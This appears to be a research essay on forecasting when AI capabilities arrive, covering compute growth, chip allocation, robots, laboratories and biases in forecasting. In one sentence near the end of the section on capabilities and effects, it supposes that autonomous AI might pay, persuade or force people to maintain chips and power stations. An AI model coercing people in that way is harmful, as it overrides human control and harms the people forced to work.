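So far, spending has grown faster than that forecast assumed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the power capacity of the data centres OpenAI uses as 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power rose even faster, about 17-fold in those two years, because newer chips do more with each watt. The company planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 figure. Its longer-term spending plans grew from $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck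 says $856bn* (2026).

Companies now have to order compute years ahead, as Anthropic's contracts show. In October, Anthropic disclosed commitments to spend $542–567 billion on compute (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Of this, $125–150 billion is for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031.

Chip production has also beaten expectations. Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted that the world's AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027. Dean expected the main limits to be high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to that memory. But computing power roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

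The leading companies cannot outgrow the rest of the industry for long. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15–20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that they can grow only as fast as chip production. Spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and it would have to more than double every year to sustain fourfold growth. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

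Other estimates of when the slowdown will come are similar. In Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Greenblatt guessed that it would come in about 2029, partly because AI chips already took up perhaps 15% of factory capacity, leaving room for fewer than three more doublings. Dean expected factory capacity to become the main limit after 2027.

### A slowdown stretches the gaps

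In the threshold model, a general slowdown delays later capabilities more than earlier ones. In the earlier example, contract drafting was 2 orders of magnitude away and chip design was 3, so at tenfold growth a year they arrive after two and three years. If growth slows to half an order of magnitude a year after the first year, they arrive after three and five years. Contract drafting still comes first, but the gap between them grows from one year to two.

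Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, found the same pattern with real data. In their model, time horizons grow in proportion to the compute used for research and training, so if compute grows half as fast, time horizons do too. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, AI would complete month-long software tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. The 50% milestone is delayed less because more of the progress towards it happens while compute is still growing fast.

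The model assumes that compute, not researchers' labour, limits the search for better algorithms. It therefore rules out AI research that speeds itself up without more chips.

### The cost of running a capability

To demonstrate a capability, a laboratory needs enough chips for one task, but common use requires enough for thousands or millions of tasks a day. A capability that uses a lot of computation per task can therefore be the first to be demonstrated and the last to come into common use.

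Suppose AI can check the engineering plans of a large building today and will be able to draft contracts in a year. All the figures in this example are invented except the rate at which computation per task falls. There are a million chips, which provide 24 million chip-hours a day, and each rents for $2 an hour. A capability becomes common when a tenth of the chips can meet demand for it.

| | Checking plans | Drafting contracts |
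|---|---|---|
| First demonstrated | Now | In 1 year |
| Chip-hours per task at first | 20,000 | 5 |
| Cost per task at first | $40,000 | $10 |
| Human fee | $2,000 | $500 |
| Cheaper than a human | In 2.6 years | In 1 year |
| Demand per day | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Common use | In 5.8 years | In 1.6 years |

At first, all one million chips together could check only 1,200 sets of plans a day. Contract drafting, by contrast, is cheap enough to sell as soon as it works.

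The example takes its rate from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which estimates that the computation needed to get a fixed score on the GPQA Diamond science test falls about 3.2-fold a year. The estimate is based on the prices of a few openly available models and ranges from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold. At either end of the range, drafting contracts is still the first task that AI does more cheaply than a human, but the wait for checking plans varies from about a year and a half to seven years.

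Scarce chips widen this gap. Chip rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI. In the example, such a rise delays affordable plan checking by almost three months but doesn't delay affordable contract drafting, because a contract would still be affordable at $13 instead of $10. Anthropic earned $2.08 for each dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026 and $1.72 in the third, a drop it blamed mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity, according to the research firm Sacra.

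For some tasks, running the model is only part of the cost. METR (2026) has proposed measuring capability by the money spent on a task, including the computation for any experiments. Experiments make up a substantial share of the total in leading AI research, so an AI researcher that costs little to run could still need many chips for its experiments.

### Which work gets the chips

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, Greenblatt argued that AI companies would probably automate their own research well before other firms' work. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested they would do this because they understand their own work best, their staff are among the highest-paid knowledge workers, and their leaders think automated research could be worth far more than the salaries it saves. A company might therefore automate AI research but not consulting, even if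 it could automate both.

Greenblatt agreed that AI companies would benefit first but put more weight on the price of compute. With enough compute, these companies could automate their own research and sell the same abilities to everyone else. But once AI can do valuable research, every chip becomes more valuable to the company that controls it, both for running AI researchers and for their experiments. Outside customers then have to pay more or go without.

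Greenblatt gave a very rough estimate of how OpenAI divided its compute at the time, and a more speculative one for a company that has automated much of its research.

| Use of compute | At the time of the interview | After automating research |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 1/4 | Almost none |
| Running AI researchers | Not listed separately | 1/5 |
| Experiments | 1/2 | 3/5 |
| Large training runs | 1/4 | 1/5 |

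The remaining customers would probably be those with the most expensive staff, such as trading firms. Automation elsewhere could stall or even reverse if an AI company outbid the software firms that had been using the same chips. Greenblatt didn't expect a reversal and thought it plausible only if AI research were automated soon and suddenly.

The same reasoning suggests that rising prices would exclude some customers before others. In the invented example, AI contract drafting uses 5 chip-hours to replace $500 of human work, or $100 per chip-hour. Checking plans replaces only 10 cents of human work per chip-hour at first. If an AI company valued its own research at $20 per chip-hour, law firms could still outbid it, but engineers would have to wait about 4.5 years instead of 2.6 for AI plan checking to be worth the price. Scarcity therefore favours AI research over work that needs a lot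 of computation for its value, even if that work has a lower training requirement.

### How companies divide their compute

The available figures don't yet show research taking compute away from customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between customers and research in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. By that estimate, customers' share rose, and Greenblatt's figure of a quarter was too low for 2025 as a whole. Dean had also expected a lower share for customers, falling from 33% in 2024 to 30% in 2025 and 13% by late 2027, while experiments grew from 4% to 35%.

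Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research in 2025 and $2.7 billion on compute for customers, so research took about 60% of the total. Research took 79% at the Chinese company MiniMax and 95% at its rival Z.ai, though those figures cover only part of the year. Both were small companies with few sales, so their high research shares don't necessarily mean that they turned customers away.

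Most research compute goes to experiments, as Greenblatt said. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and only about 10% of it went to the final training runs of models it released.

More recent evidence shows how much AI companies value compute for research. By August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and a tenth were using more than $7,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model that month for security reasons, the number of chips assigned to Astra in one group of research workloads fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. The researchers clearly had other uses for the chips, but the figures don't show whether they would have taken chips from customers for those uses.

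Anthropic also has a clear motive to have AI improve AI. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, this is the core of its business plan, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

But a company that stopped serving customers would need another way to pay for its chips. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion. If its compute bill, almost $10 billion in the third quarter, kept growing fourfold a year, the cash would last little more than a year without revenue. Investors might provide more if automated research looked promising enough, but Anthropic would be taking an enormous risk.

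The argument also depends on chips staying scarce, which is less certain than it was in the spring. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) shows that spending is still rising, but the same outlet has reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. If that continues, AI companies could have enough chips to serve customers and automate their own research at the same time.

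### Doing more tasks and doing them cheaply

Tadepalli's model helps show when research would be worth taking chips from customers. It separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research a chip can do on those tasks. Let α be that share, L the human research staff, and X the AI labour that a fixed stock of chips provides, measured in the number of researchers it equals. If α is less than X / (L + X), the total research effort is

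R = [α^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Otherwise, R = L + X. σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. Tadepalli's main estimate is 0.61, which means that extra work does not make up for the shortfall very easily. With that value, the formula gives these amounts of research, where 1 is what the human staff would do alone.

| AI labour compared with human staff | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% of tasks |
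|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 times | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11.0 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 366 |

In the top row, learning to do more tasks adds nothing, because the company has to spread the same AI labour more thinly. In the left-hand column, adding AI labour soon stops helping much, because humans still have to do half the tasks. With a fixed number of chips and people, AI research can keep speeding up only if both capability and efficiency improve fast enough.

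Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of past research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely above the factor of 2 needed to sustain the acceleration. Capability growth exceeds its own threshold by a wider margin. Tadepalli infers this growth from METR's time horizons and finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that only humans could do before. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of 200,000 simulations. Efficiency and capability both grew fast enough in 49% of the simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, since the data are weak and the estimates of efficiency gains differ by a factor of ten.

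This supports Greenblatt's argument, but only once AI can do most research tasks. When AI can do 90% of them, increasing AI labour from three to ten times the human staff adds 7 units of research, compared with 1.1 when AI can do half. A company that has just begun to automate research would therefore gain less by taking chips from customers, which may be one reason customers' share at OpenAI could rise in 2025.

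The model can't be used to confirm Greenblatt's split, because it leaves out customers and the chips used for experiments. Greenblatt and Dean both expect experiments to use far more compute than running the AI researchers themselves. If they are right, cheaper AI labour would soon produce more ideas than the available chips could test.

### When better algorithms replace construction

More efficient algorithms weaken the link between building data centres and gaining capabilities. OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, although OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Greenblatt credited algorithms with most of the progress in the two years to May 2025, and thought that a model trained with GPT-4's computation and the latest methods would have been not much worse than o3, one of the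 best models of the time.

The forecast by Whitfill and colleagues already looks too slow for the same reason. At the recent doubling time of about 3.6 months, AI would go from week-long to month-long software tasks by mid-2027, well before 2029, the date the forecast gave assuming no slowdown. Compute at the leading companies was still growing only about fourfold a year, so faster compute growth can't explain the difference. AI's contribution to research, which the model left out, probably explains part of it.

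Data centre construction still affects algorithmic progress, because the largest gains come from methods that help most in big training runs. Greenblatt guessed that AI progress would slow perhaps two or three years after compute growth does.

If algorithms improve at different rates for different tasks, a slowdown in construction can reverse the order in which capabilities arrive. Suppose that algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient each year at contract drafting and 6.3 times as efficient at chip design. If training computation grows fourfold a year, contract drafting arrives after 2 years and chip design after 2.1. If it doubles each year, chip design arrives first, after 2.7 years, and contract drafting after nearly 2.9. A forecaster who expects construction to slow should therefore move tasks with fast-improving algorithms earlier in the order. These are often tasks whose results a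 program can check.

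## Capabilities that need robots, laboratories or factories

When a capability depends on complementary infrastructure, such as robots or laboratories, a forecaster has to date the equipment as well as the AI.

### The later of two dates

Let A be the date when AI can do a task, and I the date when enough complementary infrastructure is ready for people to use the capability at scale. If companies build the infrastructure while developers are still working on the AI, the capability takes effect at the later date:

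T = max(A, I)

If companies wait until the AI works and then need L years to build, the delays add up:

T = A + L

Suppose stocking supermarket shelves needs 2 orders of magnitude more effective compute than today's frontier, and auditing a company's accounts needs 3. Auditing needs only software, but stocking shelves also needs robots that take four years to build. These figures are invented.

| Growth in effective compute | When companies start building robots | Shelf-stocking takes effect | Auditing takes effect |
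|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | They already have them | Year 2 | Year 3 |
| Tenfold a year | Now | Year 4 | Year 3 |
| Tenfold a year | Year 2, when the AI works | Year 6 | Year 3 |
| About threefold a year | Now | Year 4 | Year 6 |
| About threefold a year | Year 4, when the AI works | Year 8 | Year 6 |

In every row, a laboratory with a single robot could demonstrate shelf-stocking before auditing. But auditing takes effect first in three of the five.

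Unlike in the threshold model, the growth rate of effective compute can change the order here, because better AI models don't make the robots ready any sooner. If companies start building now, auditing takes effect first whenever effective compute grows more than about 5.6-fold a year. If they wait until the AI works, growth of 1.8-fold a year is enough. At tenfold growth, each year of waiting for robots affects the order as much as a tenfold increase in the training requirement.

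A forecaster who makes a best guess of when the AI and the robots will each be ready, and takes the later date, will usually be too optimistic. If both have an expected date of year 3, with independent errors and a standard deviation of one year, the later of the two dates is on average about year 3.6. A third requirement with the same expected date and uncertainty, such as a regulator's permission, moves the average to about year 3.8.

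### Driverless cars

Car makers already produce vehicles by the million, so driverless taxis depend less on new factories than household robots do. Operators still need a fleet with the right sensors, remote staff to help stuck cars, and permission to drive. Waymo now provides more than half a million driverless rides a week, as Sataua reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Over more than 270 million miles to June 2026, by Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death.

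Freeways have been harder. Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025, stopped in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, and gradually resumed from late July. On 5 November three of its cars entered another construction zone, near San Francisco. The next day one of its cars tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and the company paused freeway rides in its other markets too. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). Waymo says the construction zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

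Waymo already had the cars and the customers, so the AI delayed freeway driving. The company's excellent crash record doesn't contradict this, because freeway construction zones make up a tiny share of its miles. The ban also shows that permission is a separate requirement, which a regulator can withdraw. Freeway rides twice became unavailable after being on sale for months.

Forecasters disagree about whether later capabilities of this kind must take as long as driving did. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor compare driverless cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both improved through repeated practice, but AlphaZero took hours and the cars took more than two decades, because safety limited how much developers could expand each round of driving. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that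 teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours. If future AI learns from as little data as a teenager does, it will not need decades of practice to drive.

Software may learn to drive quickly, but developers also have to prove that the car is safe. Suppose human drivers cause a certain kind of accident once every 100 million miles. A fleet has to drive about 300 million miles without such an accident before its owner can be 95% confident that its rate is lower. That is slightly more than Waymo's entire record to June. Examiners can pass a teenager after a short test because they know a great deal about how people drive, but nobody has that much experience with a new AI system.

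Changing the software also makes miles driven before the change weaker evidence of how safe the cars are now. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raised this problem with Waymo's figures, and thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand. A larger fleet collects evidence faster, so the infrastructure partly determines when anyone can know the AI is good enough.

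### General-purpose robots

Moravec's paradox suggests that controlling a robot's body will be harder for AI than most office work. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that control is also the main thing robots lack. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but engineers had to program every motion because the arms could neither see nor think. Machines can evidently do skilled physical work when someone competent controls them. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later used them to build underwater structures and perform surgery.

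These examples are convincing evidence of what hardware can do, but weaker evidence of what it costs. Most of the machines did one kind of job, in places people couldn't go or where the work justified a high price. They don't show that one affordable robot could do all the jobs in a house or warehouse.

The best recent evidence on control comes from Figure, a Californian company that tested its humanoid robots in 30 unfamiliar homes. The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. Salvador reported in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026) that the robots succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour. These are the company's own results, but the sixfold difference suggests that a lack of suitable data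 is a major limit. Reliability is also a limit, because if each of the three tasks had an independent 56% chance of success, a robot would complete all three in only about 18% of homes.

Collecting the data may not take long. Davidson, in an essay for Forethought, calculates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, AI would have 300 years of experience in that job within four months. That would be far too little for today's training methods, but Davidson expects AI to invent methods that learn from as few examples as people need, and to develop them mostly on digital tasks. A method developed for one kind of task often works for another. For example, researchers first used the transformer for text, then applied it successfully to images and robot control.

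Increases in effective compute could help robots indirectly by speeding up the search for better learning methods. Davidson guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of an intelligence explosion in software. This seems more plausible for office jobs than for manual ones. Head cameras record what a plumber sees but not how hard the plumber turns the wrench, so robots may need a lot of practice of their own.

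Producing the robots is a smaller problem, because manufacturers already ship more humanoids than there is useful work for. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Other counts differ widely. According to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), another firm counted 19,100, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed more than 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. Tao and Zhang reported in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) that a second Chinese industry group put China's shipments above 40,000.

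How buyers use the robots matters more for a forecast. *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%* (杨, 2026) reports that entertainment, education, research and data collection accounted for over 60% of the shipments Counterpoint counted, manufacturing for 13% and warehouses for 5%. That makes about 4,000 robots for factories and warehouses, some of which may be on trial. *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but only a few thousand are working. It also reports that Agility Robotics earned just $174,362 in the first half of 2026, although Agility has been selling humanoids for longer than its competitors.

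If AI learned to control these robots well next year, production would become the limit. Manufacturers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). If fourth-quarter shipments matched the third quarter's, the 2026 total would be about 54,000. Shipments would then pass 10 million a year in 2030 if they quadrupled annually, or in 2034 if they doubled. Most of the third-quarter growth came from parks, shops and public venues, which are unlikely to buy 10 million robots, so sustaining either growth rate would probably require robots that do more ordinary work.

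Prices could fall quickly enough to encourage this. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock and replaced labour costing $30 an hour. Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. But Agility's largest order, from a company with ties to it, is for 1,000 robots at $300 million, or $300,000 each. By the same calculation, each of those would take about 14 months to pay for itself. Both payback times assume that the robot works as fast as a person and almost never needs help, which no general-purpose robot does yet.

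### Laboratory science

Laboratories differ from robots because building more of them doesn't shorten every experiment. Suppose that developing a drug takes three years of analysis and design followed by seven years of trials. If AI does the analysis and design 100 times as fast, those three years shrink to 11 days, but the whole project still takes just over seven years, which is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

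AI could save more time by choosing better drugs to test. A company that would otherwise have run a failed trial and then a successful one might skip the first and save seven years. It would still have to run the successful trial, and a trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years.

Approval also takes time. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give the example of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine. The US drug regulator held a key meeting on emergency use almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. A month is short compared with a trial, but officials were trying to hurry because of the emergency.

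Prediction can sometimes replace experiments. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratories would have needed 80 years to determine as many structures as AlphaFold predicted in one year. But AlphaFold was trained on structures that laboratories had already determined, and knowing a protein's shape isn't enough to establish whether a drug that binds to it is safe.

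The two writers expect these obstacles to slow progress without preventing a century's worth of it within a decade. Their main calculation combines mental work C with physical work and equipment P:

research effort = C^0.7 × P^0.3

If P never grows, making technology advance ten times as fast takes about 80 times as much mental work, compared with about 21 times without physical limits. That difference is small compared with the growth in AI labour, which could be ten-million-fold in a decade in the conservative scenario.

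The formula allows enough thinking to make up for any shortage of experiments, which sceptics doubt. A footnote gives an alternative in which researchers first do the work that can run in parallel, then increasingly have to wait for experiments that must follow one another. Progress then grows only with the logarithm of research effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort raises productivity growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, about 13 times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that the case for a tenfold speed-up is then no longer clear, especially since new ideas get harder to find. The conclusion depends heavily on which formula is more accurate, and that probably varies by field.

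They also argue that mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could supply a century of progress even if medicine made no progress. That is a fair defence of their average, but it also implies that capabilities AI can develop by reasoning and simulation would arrive first, and those that need drug trials or particle accelerators much later. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a delay for knowledge that requires experiments on people, from medicine to economic policy, because societies probably won't let developers scale up such experiments quickly.

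### Whether AI could build what it needs

The discussion so far has treated the time needed to build infrastructure as fixed. AI could shorten it by designing machines, managing builders and eventually operating the robots that build more robots. Forethought uses the term "industrial explosion" for the rapid and sustained acceleration in industrial growth that would result once machines can do almost all the work of expanding industry.

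Binder estimates how fast this growth could be from US government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017. An industry's output can't grow unless its suppliers grow too, so the tables can be used to calculate a maximum rate at which the whole system can copy itself. With robots in place of workers and nearly everything reinvested, output could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changes the result, because they are a small part of total output. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder allows for cheaper equipment and more suitable production methods and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months.

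In a simpler example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, automated factories could double in number in two years if all of them built new factories. If owners use only three-quarters of them for this, the number grows 1.75-fold every two years and doubles about every two and a half years.

A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is. That seems right, because the tables show what the machines could produce if everyone wanted them to, but don't address whether owners, voters and regulators would want that.

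Even Binder expects growth to start slowly, because today's economy has few autonomous robots and too few of the machine tools needed to make them. Total output would take several years to double once AI can do human mental work. Electricity generation would double in about four years, and again in another two. The number of robots would grow from almost none to tens of millions within a few years.

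A delay of a few years can change which capabilities take effect first, though it may matter little for predicting dates. Binder considers such a delay a rounding error, since nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. But if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a four-year delay to a physical capability lets a software capability take effect first even if it needs up to four more orders of magnitude of effective compute. Davidson's whole gap between 20% and 100% automation is four orders of magnitude.

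If companies in the shelf-stocking example wait until the AI works, they must produce enough robots in less than a year for stocking shelves to take effect before auditing. MacAskill and Moorhouse say a high-tech factory or power plant usually takes one to three years to build, not counting permits. They treat Tesla's Shanghai factory, which took ten months, as an extreme case. To meet the one-year deadline, AI would have to let companies routinely build that fast, with time left to produce the robots.

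Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions would be slower still. Electric generators did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened the first central power station. Connecting old factories to electricity brought few gains until owners redesigned the buildings, the work and the training around production lines. Humanoid robots might avoid some of this delay because they could use equipment designed for people. But the factories that gained most from electricity were the redesigned ones, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect special-purpose robots to be more efficient than humanoids in the long run.

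The AI Futures Project argues that the most eager users, not the most cautious, set the pace of adoption. In one survey, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for hospital approval. This is strong evidence about software, but a doctor can't install a surgical robot as easily as they can open a chatbot on a phone. The group accepts that there are more barriers when AI needs robots and refitted factories.

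Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) considers it quite plausible that AI would improve very quickly after automating AI research, but points out that hardly anyone has worked out how difficult it would be to build the technologies that might follow. It proposes choosing one technology, stating what the AI can do and how many copies there are, and then estimating how long development would take or what resources it would need.

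Such estimates have sometimes worked. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could get a rocket into space and gunpowder couldn't. A rocket first reached space 41 years later. Epoch AI admits that it chose examples that had succeeded. Tsiolkovsky also calculated what was possible without saying when it would happen, and forecasting the order in which capabilities arrive requires at least a rough estimate of how long each will take. For most physical capabilities, nobody has published such an estimate that takes AI labour into account.

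### When capabilities and effects come in different orders

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes a capabilities takeoff, the period in which AI systems approach and surpass human intelligence, from an impact takeoff, the period in which their effect on the world goes from significant to transformative, comparable to the industrial revolution. Davidson considers the impact takeoff more important, but harder to forecast because regulation and scarce equipment also affect it.

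In Davidson's economic model, even an unlimited amount of mental work raises output only about fourfold if equipment and technology stay the same. Going from 100 billion to a trillion human-level AI systems might therefore raise output by much less than a factor of two. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, because machines could then make more machines, while automating research alone might not. If the ability to do AI research arrives first, its largest economic effects may still have to wait for automated factories.

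Effects can also arrive closer together than the capabilities behind them, or even in the reverse order. Davidson mentions that more advanced AI may be adopted with less delay. Suppose one capability is ready in year 2 but firms need six years to adapt it, while a more advanced one is ready in year 5 and can do most of its own adaptation in a year. The first takes effect in year 8 and the second in year 6. Customers may even skip the older version. A forecaster who adds the same delay to every capability would miss this reversal.

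Scenarios in which AI systems act without any human help assume machines that can maintain industry as well as AI that can plan. Chips fail, power stations need repairs, and replacement parts depend on mines and factories. AI that could plan all of this work would still need people to do it, whether it paid, persuaded or forced them, until enough robots could take over.

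## How surprise misleads forecasters

Training requirements and infrastructure are good reasons to expect one capability before another. Forecasts are often also affected by how surprising a capability would be, which is a bad reason because surprise depends on what someone expected. The same event can astonish one person and seem ordinary to another.

### Measuring surprise

If a forecaster gave an event a probability p and it then happened, the surprise, measured in bits, is

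surprise = −log₂ p

An event brings 1 bit of surprise if it was forecast at 50%, 3.3 bits at 10%, and 6.6 bits at 1%. In the earlier example, a forecaster who gave contract drafting a 0.94 chance of arriving before chip design would get 4.1 bits of surprise if chip design came first, while one who gave it a 0.76 chance would get only 2.1 bits. Chip design would have needed the same effective compute in both cases.

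A low probability may rest on good evidence, such as a shortage of recorded examples, but the estimate of the training requirement already accounts for that evidence. A forecaster who then predicts an even later date because the capability would be amazing is counting the same evidence twice.

People may date an unprecedented capability too late because it seems absurd, or a dramatic one too early because they can easily picture it. Suppose a forecaster sets the requirement for contract drafting half an order of magnitude too high because a machine lawyer seems absurd, and the requirement for chip design half an order too low after reading a gripping story about machines designing their own chips. At tenfold growth a year, each mistake moves a date by only six months, but together they make both best guesses 2.5 orders of magnitude and lower the probability that contract drafting comes first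 from 0.94 to 0.50.

### Capabilities that seem absurd

In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do. It didn't mention answering questions, reading comprehension, image generation, programming or mathematics, the capabilities that seemed most important nine years later. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, uses the table to argue that forecasters expect future AI to be a better version of present AI. Erdil thinks extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks AI can already do a little, but that it fails for tasks AI can't do at all.

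Erdil mainly criticizes an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. The calculation starts with the roughly 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, that language models could affect, and assumes that automating 23% of those would be cost-effective. Automation would therefore make 4.6% of all tasks about 15% cheaper. Erdil considers this reasonable for a technology that is "LLMs, but better". But the calculation includes no gains from tasks outside the original 20%, however much AI improves. Leaving a capability out of a forecast amounts to giving it a probability of zero, which makes the surprise infinite if it arrives.

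Erdil would start instead from the human brain as proof that a limited amount of computation is enough for any mental task people can do. Forecasters who used comparisons with the brain have predicted dates poorly, but they at least gave some chance of arriving to capabilities that AI doesn't have yet.

The psychological evidence for this error is indirect. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, argue that whether imagining a disease makes it seem more or less likely depends on how easy it is to imagine. If the same holds for technology, people who try and fail to picture a capability could think it less likely than if they hadn't thought about it.

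If a capability seems absurd, that isn't evidence that it will come early. Erdil chose cases where sceptics were wrong, and people have little reason to remember the many absurd predictions that failed.

### Scenarios that are easy to picture

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, tested it in experiments with 877 participants. More frequent things were generally easier to recall, which is why the habit is useful, but other factors also affected ease of recall and led to systematic mistakes.

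Imagining an event once can make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978), 97 students were asked before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then rated his victory as more likely than the others did. Asking students to explain the imagined result as well made no difference. A second experiment, with 93 students and a college football team, had mixed results. Students who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better record.

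Repetition strengthens the effect, according to *Repeated simulation increases belief in the future occurrence of uncertain events* (Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau, 2023). People who have spent years discussing the same few AI scenarios may therefore overestimate how likely those scenarios are.

Adding detail to a story makes it easier to picture but can't make it more likely. If a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the whole scenario has a 33% chance. The conjunction fallacy is judging a combination of events more likely than one of those events alone. *Burdensome Details*, an essay that applies the fallacy to futurists, describes an experiment at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic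 relations in 1983, and the typical answer was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The typical answer was 0.47%, more than three times as high, though the two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone.

The analysts may have been less foolish than this suggests. Each saw only one version, and the mention of Poland gave the second group a plausible cause that the first group might not have considered. If so, the first group's forecast was too low because they had missed that cause, and the detailed scenario helped the second group avoid the same error.

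But people also make the mistake when they see both questions. When researchers asked 147 people what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65% gave a higher figure for the second. Asking for numbers out of 100 men reduced this to 25%, and also asking how many of the men were over 55 reduced it to 11%. Counting may not always help so much. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a database of replications, describes a later study in which the fallacy persisted with frequencies for one of two personality descriptions but didn't appear for the other.

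Detailed scenarios are still useful for finding possibilities. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, a forum post, recommends them for catching forecasts that don't fit together. Early in the Covid pandemic, for example, its author predicted crowded hospitals without considering that people would stay at home to avoid them. A forecaster can use a scenario to notice such omissions, then estimate the probability of each step separately.

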